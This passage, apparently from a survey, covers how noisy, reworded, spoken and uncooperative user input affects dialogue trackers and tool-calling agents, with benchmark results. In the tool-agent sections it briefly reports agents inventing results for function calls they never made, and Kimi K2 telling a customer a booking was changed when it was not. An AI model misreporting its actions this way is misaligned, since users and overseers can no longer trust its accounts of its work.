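Liu and colleagues left out one kind of altered copy at a time to find out which kinds helped. The scores below are again for BERT on MultiWOZ.

| Left out of the training mixture | Word edits | Paraphrases | Speech | Disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.23 | 89.45 | 89.86 | 92.71 |
| Word edits | 90.94 | 89.42 | 89.93 | 92.82 |
| Paraphrases | 92.24 | 88.62 | 89.80 | 92.62 |
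| Speech | 92.30 | 89.50 | 83.48 | 93.07 |
| Disfluencies | 92.15 | 89.44 | 90.00 | 85.22 |
| All four | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 |

Leaving one kind of altered copy out of training removed most or all of the gain on that kind and lowered the score on any other kind by at most a tenth of a point. Without disfluent copies, BERT scored slightly worse on disfluent speech than it did when trained on no altered copies, so the other three kinds together did not help it handle hesitation.

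Sengupta and colleagues found more transfer between kinds of typed noise, though their evidence was uncertain. Training probably transfers when two alterations expose the same weakness, as synonyms and paraphrases do in a flight model that relies on a single word. LAUG's alterations mostly require separate skills, such as finding an unfamiliar name, reading "thirteen forty five" as a time, or choosing between two valid destinations, so learning one doesn't teach the others.

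Self-corrections, such as changing one destination to another, were the hardest part of disfluent speech. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the test, BERT's score rose from 85.98 to 91.05, recovering about two thirds of the points it had lost to disfluency. Removing pauses raised the score by 2 points, while false starts and repeated words hardly mattered. All five word edits lowered BERT's score about equally, but new slot values lowered MILU's the most.

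In the King's College example, every model trained only on the original data failed. BERT recorded King's College as the destination, which would have sent the user to the wrong place. When altered training utterances always mark a correction with a phrase like "sorry, I mean", a model learns to ignore whatever comes before that phrase. Real callers signal corrections less reliably, and may just say the second place with more emphasis.

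### 240 requests from real people

For the last test, Liu and colleagues took 120 combinations of one to three details from the MultiWOZ test set. For each combination, a person spoke two differently worded requests into an ordinary computer, with whatever noise was in the room. DeepSpeech2 transcribed the recordings, and people checked the labels.

| Model | Unaltered text | Four synthetic tests, average | Real speech |
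|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.33 → 91.39 | 84.28 → 88.64 | 63.55 → 66.77 |
| BERT | 93.40 → 93.32 | 86.95 → 91.06 | 65.22 → 69.12 |

In points, BERT gained about as much on real speech as on the synthetic tests, but it had far more ground to make up. Its share of the gap to clean performance is

synthetic: (91.06 − 86.95) / (93.40 − 86.95) = 64 percent

real: (69.12 − 65.22) / (93.40 − 65.22) = 14 percent

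For MILU the shares are 62 and 12 percent.

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The score of 93.40 comes from the full written test set, and nobody tested the models on correct transcripts of the 240 spoken requests. If those requests were harder than average, BERT would have scored below 93.40 even with perfect speech recognition, and 14 percent is too low an estimate of what training achieved. The synthetic tests also apply one kind of alteration at a time, while a real utterance can be misheard, hesitant and oddly worded at once. The sample of 240 utterances is also small.

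The test on real speakers used DeepSpeech2, the same recogniser that produced the training copies, so BERT had already trained on its typical errors. This made the test easier in one respect, and a company that changed its recogniser after training might gain less.

Liu and colleagues also sorted BERT's errors on the real recordings by cause. About a quarter of the errors had more than one cause.

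| Cause of error | Original training data | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Language variety | 21 | 20 |
| Speech characteristics | 14 | 11 |
| Noise | 12 | 10 |
| Other causes | 14 | 14 |

The percentages published with these counts imply 48 errors before and 44 after. That seems too few for an F1 of 65 on 240 requests, so the count probably leaves out some mistakes. Even so, the gains were smallest for varied wording, where the number of errors barely changed, which agrees with the weak recovery on paraphrases. BERT gave no answer to "How much should I pay for the train ticket?" before or after the extra training.

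Training on the altered copies helped a little more with speech errors. Before it, BERT shortened "seventeen o'clock" to "seventeen", and afterwards it got the time right. When the speech recogniser turned "please" into "police", MILU recorded "police" as a second destination before the training and ignored it afterwards. Some labels may also be wrong. The published answer for "The train from Cambridge arrives at seventeen o'clock" lists Cambridge as the destination.

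### The same lines in synthetic and human voices

The spoken version of MultiWOZ allows a fairer comparison, because synthetic voices and real people cover the same conversations. *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* trained one 11-billion-parameter tracker on written text and another on transcripts of synthetic speech. Both training sets contained many replaced names. The text-trained tracker reached a joint goal accuracy of 52.7 percent on written conversations, which serves as the ceiling here. Whisper transcribed all the test speech.

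| Test speech | Trained on text | Trained on transcripts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | 35.6 | 41.3 | 33% |
| People reading the lines | 32.3 | 35.5 | 16% |
| People using their own words | 30.9 | 34.3 | 16% |

With the content held constant, the synthetic test overstated the benefit by a factor of two. The figure for human speech is close to LAUG's 14 percent, which makes LAUG's result look less like a small-sample accident. The human speech figure may be a little optimistic, since the people who recorded these lines corrected themselves less often than people do in natural conversation.

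Test names that also appear in the training data can inflate the benefit much further. On the original MultiWOZ development set, which shares most of its names with the training data, a smaller tracker scored 58.1 percent on written text and 47.2 on transcripts. Training on transcripts raised the transcript score to 56.0, closing 81 percent of the gap. The organisers call that result misleading. With new names and people speaking in their own words, training the same type of tracker on transcripts closed about 9 percent of the gap. LAUG's speech test started from the ordinary MultiWOZ test set, so it probably overstated the benefit of augmentation in the same way.

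Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues (2023), in *OLISIA*, the entry that won the challenge, added one kind of augmentation at a time.

| Training data | Synthetic voice | People reading | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| + new names and times | 40.2 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| + speech round trip | 40.3 | 36.0 | 34.3 |
| + paraphrases | 37.3 | 33.9 | 31.5 |

Training on new names and times gave nearly all of the gain, and most of it carried over to human voices, because a tracker that has learned to recognize an unfamiliar name from its context can do so whoever is speaking. The challenge test contained many new names, so this training suited it unusually well. Training on paraphrases lowered the score by 2 to 3 points. The paraphrases came from the generator LAUG used, and Jacqmin and colleagues suspect that some no longer fitted the conversation or the label.

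The round trip added at most 1.1 points. A few rules that rewrote times such as "quarter past 10 am" in the format of the training data added 1.5 to 2.1 points without any training. The organisers' own tracker gained 3 to 6 points from training on transcripts, so the rules may be one reason the round trip had so few errors left to fix.

Models trained on real recordings can also do poorly on a different dataset. In *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the phone calls of SpokenWOZ scored 42.6 percent on other SpokenWOZ calls and 16.6 on spoken MultiWOZ. A 1-billion-parameter version trained on spoken MultiWOZ scored 18.9 on SpokenWOZ. Adding the text of SpokenWOZ conversations, without the audio, raised that to 30.9, most of the way to the 35.6 that the same model scored when trained on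 SpokenWOZ audio. The text mainly helped the model choose the right slots and get the names right.

### Test sets that people rewrote

Another way to avoid relying on program-generated variations is to have people write them. For *RADDLE*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite MultiWOZ turns in four ways while keeping the slot values exact. One worker shortened a request about colleges to "Any college available in the center of town?", and another typed "Plz tell me addr". A fifth test used transcripts of a synthetic voice with background noise, in which 30 percent of the words were wrong. The trackers learned each domain from only 50 conversations. SOLOIST is a model similar to GPT-2 with extra training on dialogues.

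| Test | GPT-2, joint goal accuracy | SOLOIST, joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Paraphrased | 31.4 | 40.3 |
| Wordier | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| Shortened | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| Speech errors | 31.4 | 36.8 |
| Typing errors and abbreviations | 22.3 | 22.7 |

Typing errors, which LAUG doesn't include, hurt performance the most. They also erased SOLOIST's lead, so its extra training on dialogues didn't protect it against errors like "addr".

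When Peng and colleagues replaced only a tenth of the train requests with misspelt ones, SOLOIST's joint goal accuracy on trains fell from 60.5 to 37.0 percent. If each turn has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, 52 percent of seven-turn conversations contain at least one misspelt turn (1 − 0.9⁷), and one error can make every later state wrong.

Later researchers trained on synthetic noise and tested on RADDLE's utterances. In *PSSAT* (2022), a slot filler scored an F1 of 95.8 on clean utterances and 84.0 on altered ones. Adding random character edits to its training data raised the score on altered utterances to 85.8, recovering about 14 percent of the loss on average but about 1 percent for paraphrases. The match with LAUG's 14 percent is partly coincidence, since the tests are so different. In both cases, though, crude alterations in training did little to help systems handle wording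 that people had chosen themselves.

Cho and colleagues reused LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies to compare dialogue state trackers. Their score counts only turns that a tracker gets right both before and after the change. Ordinary accuracy can hide errors, since it stays the same if a change breaks ten answers and fixes ten others. Trackers that write out the state did better on disfluencies, as they had on paraphrases. The BART tracker was right both times on 36.5 percent of turns and TripPy on 27.7 percent. A developer who expects hesitant callers might therefore do better with the BART tracker, even though TripPy scores higher on the standard benchmark.

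Cho and colleagues also found that training for longer can make a tracker more brittle. After the first two passes through the training data, accuracy on ordinary conversations kept rising, while most of the robustness scores levelled off or fell. Developers usually keep the version that does best on ordinary validation data, which may not be the most robust one. Cho and colleagues also examined scrambled names that an early version of TripPy copied correctly and the final version got wrong. In more than 80 percent of these cases, the final version left the slot empty.

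Their own remedy was to train BART on eight other language tasks before training it on dialogues. The tasks were chosen to teach it to recognise paraphrases, copy exact phrases and work out what a pronoun refers to. The share of turns it got right both before and after disfluencies were added rose from 36.5 to 41.8 percent, and accuracy on ordinary turns rose from 52.5 to 55.7 percent. The gains are modest, but they can't come from learning the patterns of the program that made the test, because the training used no altered conversations.

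### Similar tests for language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole LAUG experiment with a current large language model. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the closest early attempt. It tested ChatGPT on slot-filling requests from RADDLE. ChatGPT's F1 was 71.4 on clean requests and 40.7 on misspelt ones, while a small trained model scored 96.4 and 68.3.

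They then put examples in the prompt, either whole sentences or single slot values. Altered examples beat clean ones overall when the examples were whole sentences (68.3 against 65.4), but clean examples beat altered ones when they were single slot values (71.6 against 65.6). Each kind of noise had only 30 test utterances, so neither difference is strong evidence.

ChatGPT also scored lower when errors were combined. In a second test, on voice-assistant commands, its F1 was 59.7 on clean requests, 42.1 with typing errors, 34.8 with speech errors and 27.6 with both. This supports the idea that real recordings were harder for BERT partly because a single utterance contained several problems.

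Trained models are still useful for this work. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports 95.9 percent accuracy on flight queries for the trained model RoBERTa and 84.1 percent for Claude given no examples, though the two were level on CLINC150, which covers a broader set of intents. Its speech test used 120 utterances in a synthetic voice with added noise, rather than real speakers.

Careless wording now seems to be a smaller problem for tool-calling agents than misleading tool descriptions or tool errors. *AgentRobustBench* tested 21 models on 199 requests with 22 kinds of alteration. Typing errors and rewordings, including reworded tool descriptions, lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent. Misleading tool descriptions lowered it by about 40 percent, and errors returned by the tools lowered it by about 30 percent. The researchers used a weaker model to write the typing errors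 because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, likewise found that altered tool output did the most damage across seven models. They also found that results for single alterations did not predict results for pairs.

AgentRobustBench also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of altered examples, which included misleading tool descriptions but no errors returned by tools. Compared with the same model trained on clean examples, it recovered about 27 percent of the loss from misleading descriptions and about the same share of the loss from tool errors. Its accuracy on clean requests stayed about the same. LAUG's alterations showed almost no such transfer. The paper suggests that the model had learned to keep trying after a failure, which would help with any tool that fails temporarily.

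## Impatient, incomplete and wandering users of tool-calling agents

Some variation only appears over several turns, as when customers wander off the subject, answer half of a question, lose patience or ask for something the service doesn't offer. Altering one utterance at a time can't imitate this, because such a message also changes what both sides say next.

In *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2020), Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues at IBM made an early attempt to measure how much such variation hurts dialogue systems' performance. They took nine patterns from a catalogue of 100 found in ordinary conversation and added them to existing test conversations, leaving the training data unchanged. In one pattern, the customer asks whether the assistant can help before making the actual request. In others, the customer reports a misunderstanding or asks to hear more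 about one of the assistant's services. The researchers used rules to insert the extra turns, including the assistant's replies, and read a fifth of the altered conversations to check that they still made sense.

The two test sets were KVRET, in which drivers talk to an in-car assistant, and bAbI, which consists of computer-generated restaurant bookings. In bAbI, the system picks each reply from a fixed list. Entity F1 compares the names, times and places in the system's replies with those in the reference replies.

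| Model | KVRET, entity F1 | bAbI, conversations with every reply right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BossNet | 36.3 → 21.8 | 67.2 → 37.9 |
| GLMP | 55.4 → 21.1 | 88.5 → 12.7 |

GLMP lost 62 percent of its score on KVRET and 86 percent on bAbI. The bAbI drop is so large because one wrong reply makes the whole conversation count as wrong. GLMP still got 87 percent of individual replies right, down from 99. But the team scored only the replies that were already in the original conversations, so the models were failing at replies they could get right without the extra turns.

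Most of the loss on KVRET came from customers asking to hear more about a service. This pattern lowered GLMP's entity F1 to 27.6, while no other pattern lowered it by more than about 5 points. Ganhotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer conversation and the new names in the assistant's description of its services. Reports of a misunderstanding had almost no effect, but the rules could insert them into only 35 of the 304 test conversations, compared with 151 for the question about services.

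### A simulated customer and a database

Inserting turns into a finished conversation can't show how a customer would react to the system's mistakes. tau-bench, a widely used test of tool-calling agents, therefore includes a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer and replies to whatever the agent writes.

The simulator follows a written instruction. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an airline task in which a customer short of money wants to move all his business-class bookings to economy, without changing the flights or passengers, and to know how much he has saved. The agent does not see the instruction. It has a written company policy, functions that read or change the database, and the customer's messages. It has to find his five business-class bookings, get his consent, change each one and report the total saved.

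A run succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the one correct result and the agent's replies contain the information the customer wanted. A program checks the replies by matching text. Changing only four of the five required bookings counts as a failure. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers often repeat each task because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. In *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 33 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 8 percent four times in a row.

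The benchmark itself has weaknesses. Its prompt tells the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and end the conversation only once it has achieved its goal. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, such a customer can never give up. Some tasks are also unsolvable. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who made *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instruction doesn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess.

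### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, made the simulated customer harder to serve in four ways:

- **Unavailable services.** The customer asks for something the functions don't support, such as a window seat on a train when the booking function has no seat option.
- **Digressions.** The customer chats about unrelated things, for example asking where to go first on holiday, and complains if the agent ignores it.
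- **Impatience.** After a delay or a refusal, the customer may become abusive, threatening or pushy, and stays cynical from then on. Each new setback makes an outburst more likely.
- **Incomplete messages.** The customer writes "Book train, 2" or sends a message halfway through, such as "I want to res".

A separate program tracked which details the customer had given. If the customer tried to leave early, the program made sure they still gave the remaining details, and it counted anything lost from a half-sent message as not yet given. The team also reran any conversation in which the agent never received all the necessary information. The agents therefore always got the information they needed, though not always in a convenient form.

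The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four runs. Shim and colleagues used 157 of the tau-bench tasks and 89 booking scenarios that they built from the MultiWOZ tourist conversations.

| Agent | Test | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
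| | tau-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| | tau-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| | tau-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| | tau-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
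| | tau-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Digressions did the most harm, cutting success by an average of 29 percent relative to cooperative customers. The average drop was about 18 percent for incomplete messages, 12 percent for unavailable services and 11 percent for impatience. GPT-4.1-mini coped fairly well with each behaviour alone, but when customers combined two, its success fell to as low as 76.1 percent on MultiWOZ and 33.8 percent on tau-bench.

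When customers digressed, the agents more often never made the booking. When customers demanded something the agents couldn't provide, several agents kept looking up the same function descriptions, and Qwen3-235B increasingly made up results for calls it hadn't made. The agents apologized repeatedly to impatient customers.

Incomplete messages led agents to invent argument names on MultiWOZ, where they had to look up how each function worked. This hardly ever happened on tau-bench, which puts the full function descriptions in the agent's prompt. A developer could do the same without training the agent.

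Some of the losses depend on the test's rules. An agent had 30 steps per conversation, and every apology or reply to small talk used one up. Shim and colleagues argue that 30 was enough, but they also blame the limit for many of GPT-4.1-nano's failures. They left out the eight tau-bench tasks in which handing the customer to a human is correct, because agents handed over difficult customers too readily. A company might be happy for its agent to hand over an abusive caller, but this would count as a failure on the benchmark.

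### Customers who hold information back

He and colleagues simulated difficult customers differently. A language model prompted to be impatient tends to become less so as the conversation goes on. Judges who compared the start and end of each conversation found that the trait had faded in 94 percent of cases. Shim and colleagues similarly found that a simulator relying only on a prompt caused their agents little difficulty.

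The alternative works on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally for each word. The researchers wrote four pairs of replies that differed only in, say, impatience, and calculated

trait direction = average of (activations for the impatient reply − activations for the patient one)

A program adds a multiple of this direction to the simulator's activations as it writes, and a larger multiple makes the simulated customer more impatient. With this method, the trait usually held steady or grew over the conversation.

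The resulting benchmark, tau-trait, tests agents with impatient, confused, sceptical and incoherent customers simulated by Llama-3.1-8B. It adds telecom and telehealth tasks to tau-bench's two domains. The table shows the percentage change in agents' success relative to tests with an ordinary simulated customer, averaged over the four traits.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
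|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −28.1 | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −39.6 | −19.9 |

GPT-5, the newest of the four models, had the largest drop in success in every domain. Impatient customers reduced its retail success by 62.6 percent and confused ones by 44.1 percent. The most harmful trait varied by domain. In telecom and telehealth, impatience reduced GPT-5's success by only 11.5 percent and confusion by 30 percent.

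These losses from impatience are far larger than the ones Shim and colleagues found, most likely because the customers withheld information. In the airline task about downgrading bookings, the sceptical customer objected to giving any details and grudgingly offered only his user number. Kimi K2 then told him it had changed a booking to economy, but its function call had left the cabin as business. Such customers will usually provide the details if the agent persists, but agents often don't, according to He and colleagues. A steered customer might also never mention something the task requires, in which case no agent could succeed, so part of the loss may come from the simulator.

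### Training on whole conversations

Data augmentation can cover these behaviours too, by simulating conversations instead of altering utterances. Developers did this long before tool-calling agents. Lin, Auvray and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog Simulation with Realistic Variations for Training Goal-Oriented Conversational Systems*, generated training data for Amazon's Alexa from a list of functions and at most a few dozen annotated conversations.

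Their program first draws a goal, which is a sequence of intents such as finding a film, choosing a showing and buying tickets. It estimates from the example conversations how often one intent follows another:

P(goal) = P(first intent) × P(second intent, given the first) × P(third, given the second) × …

Two rule-based programs then play the customer and the system. They exchange moves such as "deny the showing time, give a new time", and templates turn each move into a sentence. Because the programs choose each move before the sentence is written, every label is correct, which avoids most of the problems with rewording. At any turn the customer may change an earlier detail, for example from three tickets to two. If the system has already called the function, it repeats the call with the new value.

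Data that also varied the course of the conversation led to better scores than data from the same kind of generator that varied only the wording and names. The relative improvement was 18 percent for recognising names, 21 percent for choosing the next action and 52 percent for filling in function arguments. It makes sense that arguments gained most, since these are affected when a customer changes their mind.

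Shim and colleagues replaced the rules with language models. They had GPT-4.1-mini serve simulated customers in the MultiWOZ environment, then trained small models on its successful conversations. Training on cooperative customers alone raised three small models' success rates with such customers from mostly below 4 percent to over 90 percent. The table shows how adding difficult customers to the training affected Qwen2.5-3B.

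| Customers in training | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 |
| All four difficult kinds added equally | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 |
| More incomplete messages in the mix | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 |

With equal shares, average success on the four difficult kinds rose from 75.6 to 85.3 percent. That recovers about 60 percent of the shortfall from the cooperative score, close to the 64 percent that BERT regained in the LAUG experiment. Success on requests for unavailable services rose most, from 61.2 to 85.7 percent, presumably because the training data now included examples of turning a customer down. Incomplete messages still had the lowest score.

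This is matched augmentation, because the same simulator produced the training and test customers. A study by Saeidi and colleagues suggests that training on simulated conversations doesn't carry over reliably to new tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on successful simulated retail conversations and tested them in retail and other domains. With the simplest version of the training, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent in retail and from 22.5 to 30 percent in telehealth, but fell from 32.5 to 13.5 percent in the airline domain.

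### When training on incomplete customers doesn't help

In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Not Every User Says It All*. Their simulated customer is cooperative, but a program replaces some sentences of each reply with "[inaudible]" before the agent sees them. The customer doesn't know what went missing, so the agent won't get the lost details unless it asks.

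They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task several times and is trained to make the choices from its better attempts more often. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's success on retail tasks from a later version of tau-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. Each cell gives the result with complete replies, then with 40 percent of sentences missing.

| Customers in training | tau-bench retail | ToolWOZ |
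|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 → 32.0 | 77.3 → 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 → 41.2 | 85.5 → 74.6 |
| 20% of sentences missing | 45.1 → 40.2 | 84.0 → 77.1 |
| 40% of sentences missing | 47.1 → 39.2 | 85.9 → 74.8 |

Training with customers who gave incomplete replies did not reliably make agents better at serving them. The best result, 77.1 against 74.6, is well within the 6.1-point spread between three runs of one setup. Mixing complete and incomplete customers, or making the replies gradually worse, also gave no gain larger than that spread.

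A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask questions five times as often after a missing sentence, but success on ToolWOZ rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one.

Bao and colleagues then went back to 150 moments in ToolWOZ conversations where a needed detail seemed to have gone missing. Restoring the customer's original reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat, at that moment, recovered 41 percent of this gain, or 25 percent counting only the 105 cases that passed a closer check. Asking whenever anything was missing recovered 12 percent. The agents apparently couldn't tell which gaps mattered, and they listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

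Their remedy changes how training assigns credit. Ordinarily, every turn of a conversation gets the same credit, so a useful question and a pointless repeated search both benefit if the booking succeeds. In the new method, STAGPO, the agent writes a hidden note before each turn recording what the task needs, what is missing and what its latest function calls returned. Training then compares turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation:

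credit for a turn = credit for the whole attempt + (value of this turn − average value in that situation) / spread of results on the task

The value is 0.95 to the power of the number of turns left, or zero if the attempt fails. Suppose three attempts reach a point where only the date is missing. One agent asks for it and books the table four turns later, for a value of 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The other two guess and fail, so the average value is 0.27. If half of all attempts at the task succeed, the spread is 0.5, and the question gets an extra (0.81 − 0.27)/0.5, or about 1.1, on top of the 1.0 that every turn of the attempt receives. The same calculation subtracts about 0.5 for each guess.

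With 40 percent of sentences missing from customers' replies, STAGPO raised ToolWOZ success from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model. On tau-bench the larger model gained 3.5 points, but its 1-point lead over another training method is within the noise. Much of the benefit came from better credit assignment rather than practice with incomplete replies, since the larger model reached 80.8 percent on ToolWOZ even when trained only on complete replies.

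It is unclear why difficult customers helped in the earlier experiment and not in this one. Shim and colleagues' small model could copy a stronger agent that had already succeeded, while Qwen3.5-4B could learn only from its own attempts. Their simulator also re-sent the missing part of any half-finished message. The "[inaudible]" marker shows the agent that something is missing, but a person who forgets to mention a date gives no such sign.

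### Simulated customers and real ones

Shim et al., Saeidi et al. and Bao et al. all tested their trained agents on simulated customers. Those tests are useful only if simulated customers behave like real ones, which two 2026 studies checked by replacing the simulator with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three per task. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

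People were much blunter than GPT-4o. About 29 percent of their turns were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's, and 15.3 percent contained polite phrases, compared with 49 percent of GPT-4o's. This fits Zhang and Yu's finding that people write more carelessly to chatbots than to human staff. The models also tended to give more details at once and were less likely to accuse the agent when it made a mistake.

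To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues scored the match on each habit as

match = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 48. The overall index averages the scores for four groups of such habits with two measures of agreement, one for the agent's success rates and one for the customers' ratings of the agent. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

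The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks when people acted as customers. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, and it completed 77.8 percent with the most helpful of them. An agent's score on the standard test can therefore be as much as 14 points too high.

Seshadri and colleagues looked at who the customers were. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four retail tasks from a pool of 18, with GPT-4o as the agent. The pool had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, which the team set by running GPT-4o with a simulated customer five times and counting successes. Their measure of mismatch is

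mismatch = Σ (share of conversations at each level) × |success with people − success with the simulator|

For Americans it was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed 60 percent of the time with the simulator. Selection probably explains part of the mismatch on the hardest tasks, since the agent had failed some of them every time through bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

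| Customers | Tasks completed (%) | Mismatch with simulator (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

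Across all ages, speakers of African American Vernacular English completed 39.4 percent of tasks and speakers of Standard American English completed 50.6 percent. The gap remained significant after the team controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so its figure is rough.

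The study groups participants by the dialect they reported speaking, so its results don't show how much of that dialect they typed or whether it caused the failures. However, the agent put wrong arguments into function calls more often for these speakers (39.0 percent of tasks, compared with 25.2 percent), an error that unfamiliar wording could cause.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. The customer was at fault in 62 percent of the failures with real customers and 40 percent of those with the simulator. Real customers misread their instructions or carried out only part of them, while the simulator seldom made these mistakes. Developers who look only at simulated failures will probably focus on the agent's mistakes and spend too little time on helping customers who have left something out.

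Both studies probably understate the gap, because their participants were recruits following written instructions, much like the crowd workers who made MultiWOZ, and had none of their own money at stake.

Better simulators may be possible. Nourbakhsh and colleagues showed judges pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated one. The judges identified the simulated user over 98 percent of the time when it was a general-purpose model, but did no better than chance when it was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users. Sounding human may not be enough, though. Zhou and colleagues tested four other models built for simulation or human-like behaviour, and all four scored below the best general-purpose ones. A prompt describing how real customers behave made GPT-5-mini's index worse, from 70.9 to 64.6.

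### Which behaviours still cause failures

The newest agents do well with cooperative customers. Yano and colleagues reran the English tau-bench with corrected scoring, because the original scoring dropped conversations that ended in empty replies instead of counting them as failures. Under the corrected scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87.3 percent of airline tasks and 81.3 percent of retail tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well. The correction affects small models most. Qwen3.5-4B's score on the airline tasks fell from 93.3 to 28.7 percent. On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7 percent of airline tasks and 84.5 percent of retail tasks.

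At this level, the simulator causes some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol classified GLM-5.2's 63 failures on the Japanese retail tasks and attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues suspect that their simulator follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

Missing and withheld information still causes failures, both for GPT-5 with impatient or confused customers and for small 2026 models with lost sentences. GPT-5.5 also struggled on *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark that includes impossible and underspecified tasks, scoring 41.8 on one of its two measures and 23.5 on the other. The agents tested often carried on without noticing that a request needed clarifying, made up the missing answer, asked unhelpful questions or forgot what the customer had said earlier.

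Digressions caused the most trouble for the 2025 models that Shim and colleagues tested, and even the strongest models struggled with customers who combined two difficult behaviours. Neither that study nor tau-trait tested an agent newer than GPT-5, so these weaknesses may have shrunk since. Bad temper alone seems to do little harm as long as the customer still provides the details. Agents with full descriptions of their functions can also mostly handle brief messages, although even then Llama-3.1-70B succeeded about a quarter less often.

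## Unsupported and ambiguous requests

Most of the tests so far check that a system gives the same output when users word the same request differently. A system can also miss differences that should change its response. It may cancel a booking when the user only asked how cancelling works, or act on a guess when the request was too vague.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, named both errors. A model is over-sensitive if it changes its response when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and over-stable if it keeps its response when the meaning does change. Given their example pair, "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee", a model that offers to bring coffee both times is over-stable.

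One study tested two models trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. It negated the first verb of each message, or swapped a word for its opposite, such as "install" for "uninstall". It then scored each model's reply against the one a person had written to the original message, using an F1 on technical verbs. If the changes had affected the replies as they should, the scores would have fallen. Neither model's scores changed significantly. VHRED, one of the two, scored 5.94 before negation and 6.06 after.

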